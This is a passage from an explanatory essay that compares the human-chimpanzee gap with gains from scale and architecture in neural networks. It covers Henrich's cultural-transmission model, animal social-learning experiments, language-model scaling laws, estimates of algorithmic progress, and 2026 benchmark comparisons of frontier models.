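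Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give an account that partly supports both sides. Graphs of ability against scale usually show one trained model at each size. The team instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups were still visible on a continuous measure of error.

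Success also required a minimum size. One-layer models failed on the longer sums however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on. When the team varied depth and width separately, the first successful models had three layers or two heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most models succeeded. A graph of one typical model at each size would therefore have put the threshold at too large a size.

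The team's results on real language models are less impressive than they look. They reset the last layer of Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news articles and multiple-choice questions, using 80 different random resets. The models with half a billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Those with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around the guessing level or above. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a sudden gain on a test of knowledge can reflect a much simpler skill.

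In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of such jumps. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten random starts at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, as some attention heads started attending to the previous token and others started copying.

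To test whether these attention patterns caused the improvement, the team copied them from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain, so the earlier model must already have had most of the other machinery it needed. This is strong evidence that a few missing connections can hold back an ability, though only for small models and simple tasks. Architecture also affected the difficulty. On one artificial task, MLP-Mixer, which combines tokens differently, was about ten times better than a transformer at learning the right pattern.

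### Whether the threshold is in the mind, the task or the measure

If a jump disappears when testers give partial credit, and partial credit reflects something users care about, the threshold comes from the measure. If the system improves smoothly but the task is worthless unless every step succeeds, the threshold comes from the task. We need stronger evidence to conclude that the threshold is in the mind itself. The jump should remain on a graded measure, and preferably we should be able to identify a mechanism that is present after the jump but not before. The formation of an induction head meets this standard.

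Tests of apes rarely show whether an animal is learning a task slowly or can't learn it at all. Many count the trials an animal needs to reach a set accuracy, which hides any improvement below that level. For example, bonobos failed to learn the order of two coloured squares in 2,400 trials. They may have been learning more slowly than people if their accuracy was gradually rising, but they may have lacked something that people have if it stayed at chance throughout.

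The information-capacity theory allows for both partial success and complete failure in other species. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect other species to partly succeed at abilities thought to be uniquely human, but their ABAB example implies complete failure below a certain memory size. The evidence on relations among four items fits partial success better. Apes sometimes solve these problems, especially after learning symbols for "same" and "different". A symbol can stand for two items and the relation between them, which leaves the ape with less to remember. These problems therefore seem to be demanding for apes rather than beyond a fixed limit of their minds.

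What further improvement could bring also depends on where the threshold lies. A missing circuit can be gained only once, but a mind can take on longer tasks each time its error rate falls, and the formula has no limit at the human level.

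## Knowledge accumulated across generations

Reliability matters in passing on a skill, just as it does in finishing a long task. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of learning a skill correctly from the last, the skill lasts about ten generations on average. At 95 per cent, it lasts about twenty. A species that copies skills slightly better keeps them for much longer, and so has more time to improve on them.

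Some researchers think that humans gained mainly an ability to learn from one another, and that most of today's gap between humans and chimpanzees consists of what people have accumulated since. This is usually called cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows over generations because each learns from the last and adds to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends a strong version of this view in *The Secret of Our Success*. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise him as arguing that the products of cumulative culture, not the "smartness" of individuals, let humans live in so many habitats and dominate other animals.

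Vinding argues that much of today's gap opened after the first humans appeared, since they could presumably have learned modern mathematics if someone had taught them. That seems right about collective capability, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees accumulated so little knowledge in the same time since the two lineages split.

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Michael Tomasello, Esther Herrmann and their colleagues proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that human children develop social skills very early, such as following another person's gaze and copying how someone does a task. On this view, children use these skills to learn language, tool use and ways of reasoning from the people around them. If the hypothesis is right, much of what looks like superior general intelligence in adults is learned from other people.

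The toddlers' results on Herrmann's battery broadly fit this hypothesis. It also predicts that a gap in physical reasoning should open later, as children learn from others. That is harder to test because human brains also mature slowly, so either cause could widen the gap with age. The odd-one-out experiments are some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, because young children learned the rule much faster than chimpanzees before they had any schooling, though they already had language.

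Henrich's book also describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek, in Yandruwandha country in the Australian interior. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently without preparing it in the way that made it safe. In the 1840s the 129 men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their ships near King William Island, where Inuit had hunted for generations.

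These deaths are good evidence that a human brain can't replace local knowledge within a year or two. They are much weaker evidence that the brain matters little, since the people who had the knowledge also had human brains.

### How culture could enlarge the brain

Henrich argues that culture also changed human genes. Once a group has useful skills to pass on, individuals who learn well from others tend to leave more offspring, so natural selection favours brains that are better at learning. Better learners preserve more skills and add to them, so the next generation has more to learn and benefits from still better brains.

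Culture can also help meet the brain's energy needs, since cooking is a learned practice. In the earlier equation for the best brain size, culture would both increase the benefit of brain tissue and reduce the burden of supporting it, so brains could grow a good deal even if neither effect was large.

This feedback is hard to start. Animals with few traditions have little worth copying, so extra brain tissue for copying uses energy and brings almost no benefit. That could explain why only one lineage completed the process. Having only one case also makes the idea hard to test.

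### Henrich's model of copying and loss

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, wrote an equation for when a skill improves over generations and when it decays. *N* people all try to copy whoever is best at something, such as making nets. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread of β, so a few people end up better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The equation follows in four steps:

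1. If the most common level of skill is *m*, the long tail pulls the average up to *m* + 0.577β.
2. The best of *N* people should have a skill of about *m* + β(0.577 + ln *N*), which is β ln *N* above the average.
3. The next generation copies that person. Its average is below the best person's skill by α − 0.577β.
4. Adding the gain from choosing the best to the loss from copying gives the change in average skill per generation: −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

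Skill grows if this number is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population, exp(α/β − 0.577). The table shows how quickly the critical population rises with the ratio of copying loss to spread, and what happens to a group of 400 learners.

| Copying loss ÷ spread (α/β) | Critical population | Change in skill per generation with 400 learners |
|---|---|---|
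| 5 | 83 | +1.57β |
| 6 | 227 | +0.57β |
| 7 | 616 | −0.43β |
| 8 | 1,674 | −1.43β |

At a ratio of 7, the group of 400 slowly loses the skill. If its members lose one-seventh less in copying, the ratio falls to 6 and they slowly improve. The change in any one generation is small, but after a hundred generations at these rates, the group would have lost 43β of skill at a ratio of 7 and gained 57β at a ratio of 6. A small change in minds could therefore have a very large effect, because, as in the fission example, the outcome depends on which side of a threshold a repeated process falls.

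The growth would eventually stop. Better tools are usually harder to copy, so α should rise as the skill improves, until gains and losses balance again at a higher level of skill.

Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities and asked what a change in *N* would do; he did not use the model to compare species. Applying it to apes and humans means changing α and β instead, and the critical population depends only on their ratio. If a better brain made copying more accurate by reducing the average loss and the spread in equal proportion, the critical population would not change. Perfect copying, with both at zero, would preserve a skill but never improve it. For a group's skills to start improving, a mental change has to reduce the average loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the useful variation.

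Nobody has good measurements of α or β for any real skill, so the figures in the table only illustrate how the model works. They show that how well people copy a skill can matter more than how many people there are. Lowering α/β by one has the same effect on the rate of change, in units of β, as multiplying the population by 2.7.

### The disputed losses in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few tools. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

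The archaeological record suggests that some of this difference came from loss. Rocky Cape, a site in Tasmania, had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago it had one for every fifteen, and bone tools then vanished from the record. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

In the model, some skills can decline while others improve. If isolation cut the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from slow improvement to decline, while one with a ratio of 6 would keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 people at European contact, of whom perhaps 800 were adults who might learn a given skill from one another.

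He also considered whether Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in a cold maritime climate. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is further south and has similar winds and prey. Its people used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. Climate is therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though the two places differ in many other ways.

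Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that there was any general loss. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which were harder. Henrich describes their boats as crude canoe-rafts, while Vaesen and colleagues describe them as seaworthy bark canoes.

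The evidence about fishing is no clearer. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, which looks like the loss of an important source of food. But Henrich cites Everett Bassett's suggestion that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. If so, Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that never developing fishing would be just as puzzling as losing it. That may be true, but a skill that a population never had can't be an example of decay. Tasmania is a possible case of cultural loss, and arguments shouldn't rely on it heavily.

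### Criticisms of the model

A more general objection is that the link between population size and skill depends on whom people copy. Simulations show no such link when everyone copies their own parents or does what most people do. Vaesen and colleagues argue that children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents.

Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already dealt with this. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, and their parents otherwise, the whole rate of change is multiplied by *p*, so skill grows or decays more slowly but the critical population stays the same. They also cited evidence that people in such societies often learn first from their parents and then update when they see someone more successful.

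However, the equation assumes that copying a parent involves no average loss, since average skill stays constant when *p* is zero. If copying a parent loses as much as copying an expert, the change per generation becomes −α + β(0.577 + *p* ln *N*). With a ratio of 6 and *p* at one-half, the critical population rises from 227 to about 51,000. That figure is too high if the skill gap between skilled families and the rest grows, because the best person would then be further above average. But it suggests that the reply is premature, and that how people learn from their parents could matter a great deal.

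The benefit of a larger population also depends on the assumed distribution of skill. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, discusses a suggestion by Bentley and O'Brien that Henrich's result depends on using a Gumbel distribution where a normal one would be more realistic. Henrich found the same pattern with a logistic distribution, but that also has a fairly heavy upper tail. If a population grows from 100 to 10,000, the skill of its best member should improve by about 3.6 standard deviations under the Gumbel distribution, but only about 1.3 under the normal.

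Tests on real societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and only two found that population mattered. Henrich and colleagues object that many of these studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information. A small band that trades with its neighbours could have a large effective population. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures the contact between groups.

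Some positive evidence comes from one of the critics. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can spend years practising one craft. That practice could produce better tools even if having more people to copy made no difference.

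Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups built up more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over the generations only when each person had one predecessor to learn from, and people working alone improved by about as much. Seeing more planes may have overloaded participants' memories. Four predecessors are far fewer than a population of hundreds, but the result suggests that having more people to copy helps only if learners can tell which one to copy and remember what that person did.

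In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues say they never rejected the relevance of population size outright, only its use to explain archaeological patterns. Most of the dispute is therefore about population size, *N*. The idea that a small mental change can start cultural growth depends more on α and β, which the archaeological tests barely address.

### Whether animals can learn what they could not invent

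Some researchers believe that only humans can pick up skills that are too hard for them to invent, which would make this ability a plausible candidate for the crucial change. They argue that apes don't copy know-how at all. Seeing another ape use a tool may draw an ape's attention to the tool or the food, but it then works out the technique for itself. On this view, an ape's culture can contain only what a single ape could reinvent, its "zone of latent solutions".

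Captive apes reinvent a lot on their own. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees with no demonstrator eventually discovered all but two of the methods for getting at some bait. To show that chimpanzees copy know-how, researchers therefore needed a task that chimpanzees could learn from others but not invent.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that worked like a vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, drop in the ball and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay nearby. The chimpanzees lived in two groups, and in three months none of them solved it, although they tried often and each group once broke the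 lid off.

The team then trained one female in each group, which took eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after seeing at least nine successes. A statistical analysis found that chimpanzees learned faster the more successes they had watched. A chimpanzee that had seen ten learned at least 5.6 times as fast as an otherwise similar one that had seen none.

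The experiment makes it hard to maintain that chimpanzees can learn only what they could easily invent. It doesn't show whether watching taught them the whole sequence or only that the ball and the drawer went together, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave this question to later studies. Copying was also unreliable, as one chimpanzee watched 289 successes without ever succeeding itself.

On the same day, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, reported a similar result for an insect. To open a box and reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even in training, bees ignored the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it, and each demonstrator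 took about two days to train.

Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator, and five learned to open the box without receiving a reward for the first step. All five had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. The samples are small, but a skill may spread more easily when its steps run together, because the learner has less to connect.

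If a bumblebee can learn from others what it fails to discover alone, the basic ability can't be uniquely human or require a large brain. The human advantage must lie in how reliably people copy, how long a sequence they can manage and how readily they learn from others. This fits better with a model in which small improvements in copying have large effects than with one in which humans gained a wholly new faculty.

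Neither study, though, showed culture accumulating. The experimenters supplied the invention, and the animals took one step beyond what they had managed alone. Cumulative culture requires someone to improve the skill and others to copy the improvement, many times over. Demonstrations also seem not to help with some tasks. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) tested four chimpanzees with several kinds of social information, and none learned. Four animals are too few to establish a limit for the species, but human ancestors did pass on the skill of making stone flakes.

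### Why culture and individual ability are hard to separate

A human who grows up with human culture may become an engineer, but one who grows up without it would have no language and few tools. A chimpanzee raised with human culture, like the bonobo Kanzi, learns more than a wild ape but far less than a child, and one raised without it lives as chimpanzees do. Most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees appears only when a human brain and human culture come together. Culture looks decisive if we compare the two humans, while the brain looks decisive if we compare the human and the chimpanzee raised with human culture. Both comparisons are correct, so dividing the credit between brain and culture is as hard as dividing it between brain size and algorithms.

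Individual ability and accumulated culture also make each other more useful. A larger memory helps a child copy a longer sequence of steps, but it helps much more if the adults nearby know a long sequence worth copying. Culture in turn improves what a person can do alone. Someone who has learned to count can keep track of quantities they could otherwise only estimate, much as learned symbols helped chimpanzees compare pairs.

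Researchers could measure α and β directly by teaching apes and children the same new skill and having each learner serve as the model for the next. They would record the average loss at each step and how often a learner does better than its model. If children lost only slightly less than apes, but their skills grew along the chain while the apes' decayed, that would be direct evidence that a small individual difference can become a large cultural one. If children also made many more useful improvements, better copying would be only part of the explanation.

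## What larger scale and new architectures have added in artificial neural networks

Engineers routinely train one artificial network design at several sizes, or two designs at the same size, and compare the results. Nobody can do the equivalent with chimpanzees by enlarging the cortex while keeping its wiring and the animal's upbringing the same. In small networks, these comparisons separate the effects of scale from those of architecture quite well. The companies that build the largest networks no longer publish enough for outsiders to make such comparisons.

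### How error falls as networks grow

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data were plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters, *N*, as

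*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076,

where *N*₀ is a fitted constant. Similar formulas held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050. These formulas are power laws, so every doubling of *N* cuts the loss by the same proportion, here about 5 per cent.

A fourfold increase in parameters is the closest analogue to the difference between chimpanzee and human brains. It reduces the loss by 10 per cent (4^−0.076 ≈ 0.90). Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

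A 10 per cent drop in loss is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm. By the formula, a network with 46 million parameters has a loss of about 3.0, and one four times larger has a loss of about 2.7. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 5.0 per cent to 6.7 per cent. Over 100 tokens, that makes the real text about ten trillion times as probable under the larger network. But the loss doesn't show which tasks the extra accuracy makes possible. For example, no one could have predicted from the 10 per cent figure alone whether the larger network would learn to add.

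The arrangement of the layers had surprisingly little effect on loss. A wide network with six layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. By the formula, though, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes nearly 50 per cent more parameters, so the difference is much larger when measured in parameters. Networks with only one layer did not fit the trend, which makes sense if copying a pattern from earlier in the text needs two layers.

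### How much data a larger network needs

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the network larger. With ten times the compute, the network should be about five times larger and be trained on only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and disagreed. Their formula has separate terms for size and data:

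*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. Increasing only the parameters or only the data soon stops helping. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a network that is too small can't represent the additional patterns in a larger dataset, and its parameters remain undertrained if there is too little data.

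Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. A network four times the size of another can therefore be more or less capable than it, depending on how much data each was trained on.

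Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the disagreement to how Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small network, while Hoffmann's team included them.

Later fits also differ. Hoffmann's formula gives an exponent of 0.154 for compute once *E* is subtracted. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 with different data and cite a recent study that found 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.154, halving the remaining error takes about 90 times the compute, the figure used earlier. At 0.093, it takes about 1,700 times. The amount of compute needed to lower the error is therefore very uncertain, though it is large on every fit.

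### What a fourfold advantage is worth in a game

Jones's Hex experiments show that the same sort of advantage can matter much more in a contest. A network with twice its opponent's compute won two games in three, which Jones noticed is what a simple lottery would produce. In this lottery, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three, so the odds of winning equal the ratio of compute. Jones suggests that each network may have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning.

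The match is only approximate. At 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, the odds of winning equal the compute ratio raised to the power of 1.25 (500 divided by 400). A player with twice the compute should win 70 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent in the lottery, and one with four times the compute should win 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent.

An 85 per cent win rate sounds far more impressive than a 10 per cent lower loss, but the two figures come from different kinds of network and shouldn't be converted into each other. Even a slight advantage can produce a high win rate, because the better player has many chances to use it during a game and only the winner is recorded. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar power laws for playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

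Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some level of compute, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea. He found no such jump in Hex, although he says a game with more complicated rules might behave differently. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and below a certain minimum of compute a network played no better than at random. Extra compute that greatly improves play on a small board may therefore make no visible difference on a large one.

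### Why the transformer's advantage may grow with scale

Before transformers appeared in 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, the most successful of which was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text so far, rather than looking back at earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted as well as transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later, when there was more earlier text to keep track of.

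Researchers usually express the value of a better design as how many times less compute it needs to reach the same loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this factor at 7.2 for the transformer, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The transformer lowered the loss by only 4.6 per cent in their analysis, but getting the same improvement from scale alone would have taken about seven times as much compute. Their method gives almost the same factor at every scale, 6.6 even with a thousandth of the compute.

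Gundlach and colleagues checked whether the saving really is fixed. Suppose that, after subtracting *E*, the old design has a loss of *A* × *C*^−*a* with compute *C*, and the new design has a loss of *B* × *C*^−*b*. If the new design needs only *C*′ to match the old one, the saving is

*C*/*C*′ = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*b*) × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

When the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. When the new design's loss falls faster (*b* is greater than *a*), the saving grows as compute increases.

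The team trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves gave a saving of about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute and, for an early kind of transformer, 352 times at 2023 levels.

Most later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, seem to have reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor regardless of scale, because removing several of them at once shifted the curve but hardly changed its slope. Most reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a total reduction of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

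Mixture-of-experts models provide another fixed saving, of about twofold according to earlier work cited by Gundlach and colleagues. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so most parameters are unused for any given token. This makes parameter counts harder to compare. If GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, as rumoured, the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters overstates how much more computation it did per token than GPT-3.

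The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is good within the range the team tested but weak beyond it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the extrapolation extends to around 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs well, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

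If this is right, a small test can badly underrate a new architecture. A design might even do worse than its rivals at small scale and better at large scale. Similarly, a change to an ape's brain might have had little effect until the brain grew, although these experiments don't show that this happened.

### Dividing the credit between design, data and compute

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress since 2012 came from better methods. They fitted an extended version of Hoffmann's formula to 231 language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That would amount to a 22,000-fold reduction between 2014 and 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold.

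Better methods help more when there is more compute, so the credit each receives depends on the order in which they are added, as it did with brain size and algorithms. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the earlier example, where a larger brain accounted for three-eighths or three-quarters of the gain depending on the order, its Shapley share would be nine-sixteenths. By this method, larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language modelling, depending on which models they compared. From an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-3, their share was about 93 per cent.

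We can't tell from an average what would have happened without one of the factors. Ho and colleagues note that the transformer may have made it worthwhile to use so much more compute. In that case, some of the gain credited to scale also depended on architecture.

Their eight-month figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time between six and eight months, but Epoch AI's wider survey found estimates ranging from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold saving per year. The survey's author, who also worked on the 2024 study, accepts that the study's growth rate could be as much as nine times too high, partly because the study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

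Gundlach and colleagues combined the efficiency gains from individual changes and reached a smaller total of 3,360 times by 2023. The switch to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's accounted for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale. The apparent speed of progress also depends heavily on the architecture used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but remains a constant two times more efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer.

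Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most supposed progress in algorithms was progress in data, though he thinks new architectures and training methods have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small transformers with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data gave a 12-fold saving and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold saving. Using both gave about a 15-fold saving, by their annual figure, well below the 44-fold saving expected from multiplying the two.

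This doesn't contradict the result for LSTMs, because even the oldest recipe in the experiment, GPT-2's, was a transformer. Patel and Han also warn that clean data probably matter more for small networks than for large ones. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that hardly shows up in a test of small networks.

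### Training models to reason

Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely, to train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The network can keep the same size and layout, but it takes many more steps between the question and the answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though it also required much more compute at inference.

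Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That is a large difference for a change in training. But developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, and other models might have improved faster if developers had worked on them more.

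The timing doesn't quite fit either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. But models come out some time after the research behind them, and the date of such a change is hard to estimate, so reasoning could still be the main cause.

The amount of reasoning a model does can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 43 on another combined index at its low-effort setting and 57 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested Astra at maximum effort, it scored 53, only 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two comparisons use different editions of the scores, but the 14-point difference between settings is still more than twice the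 difference between models.

### How far apart the leading models are

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The table shows time horizons at 50 per cent success, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), next to scores on the Epoch index.

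| Model | Released | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161 | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | — |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew about 45-fold. An index score has no natural unit, but Epoch AI translates it into expected scores on particular tests. The expected score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as the index rises, so a few index points can make a big difference where the curve is steep and almost no difference where it is flat. The index scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a 90 per cent interval of 158 to 170, which includes Astra's score.

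Time horizons are even less certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. Its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but one of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR estimated the horizon of an early version of the later Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

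The time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The shorter horizon is 9 per cent of the longer one, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 32 per cent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent horizon is of little use to someone who needs reliable work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all and none involves working with others. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

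The widest recent gaps are on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra, but that depends on the harness, the software through which the model plays. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reports that the same network scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent, 37 points higher, on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model.

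Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was smaller on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6 per cent for Astra and 65.7 per cent for Sol, although Astra took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. A user could reasonably describe the difference as a modest gain in accuracy or a near doubling of speed.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of these gaps comes from scale and how much from architecture. OpenAI has not published Astra's parameter count, and it credits years of work on several kinds of training together. Parameter counts might mislead anyway. Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as would be optimal for their size under Hoffmann's balance, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The closest thing to a public test of scale was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing,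 and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how it added to doubts about larger training runs. But it was only one model, and OpenAI kept its size secret too, so it can't show how much scale contributes.

### Steady progress and sudden jumps

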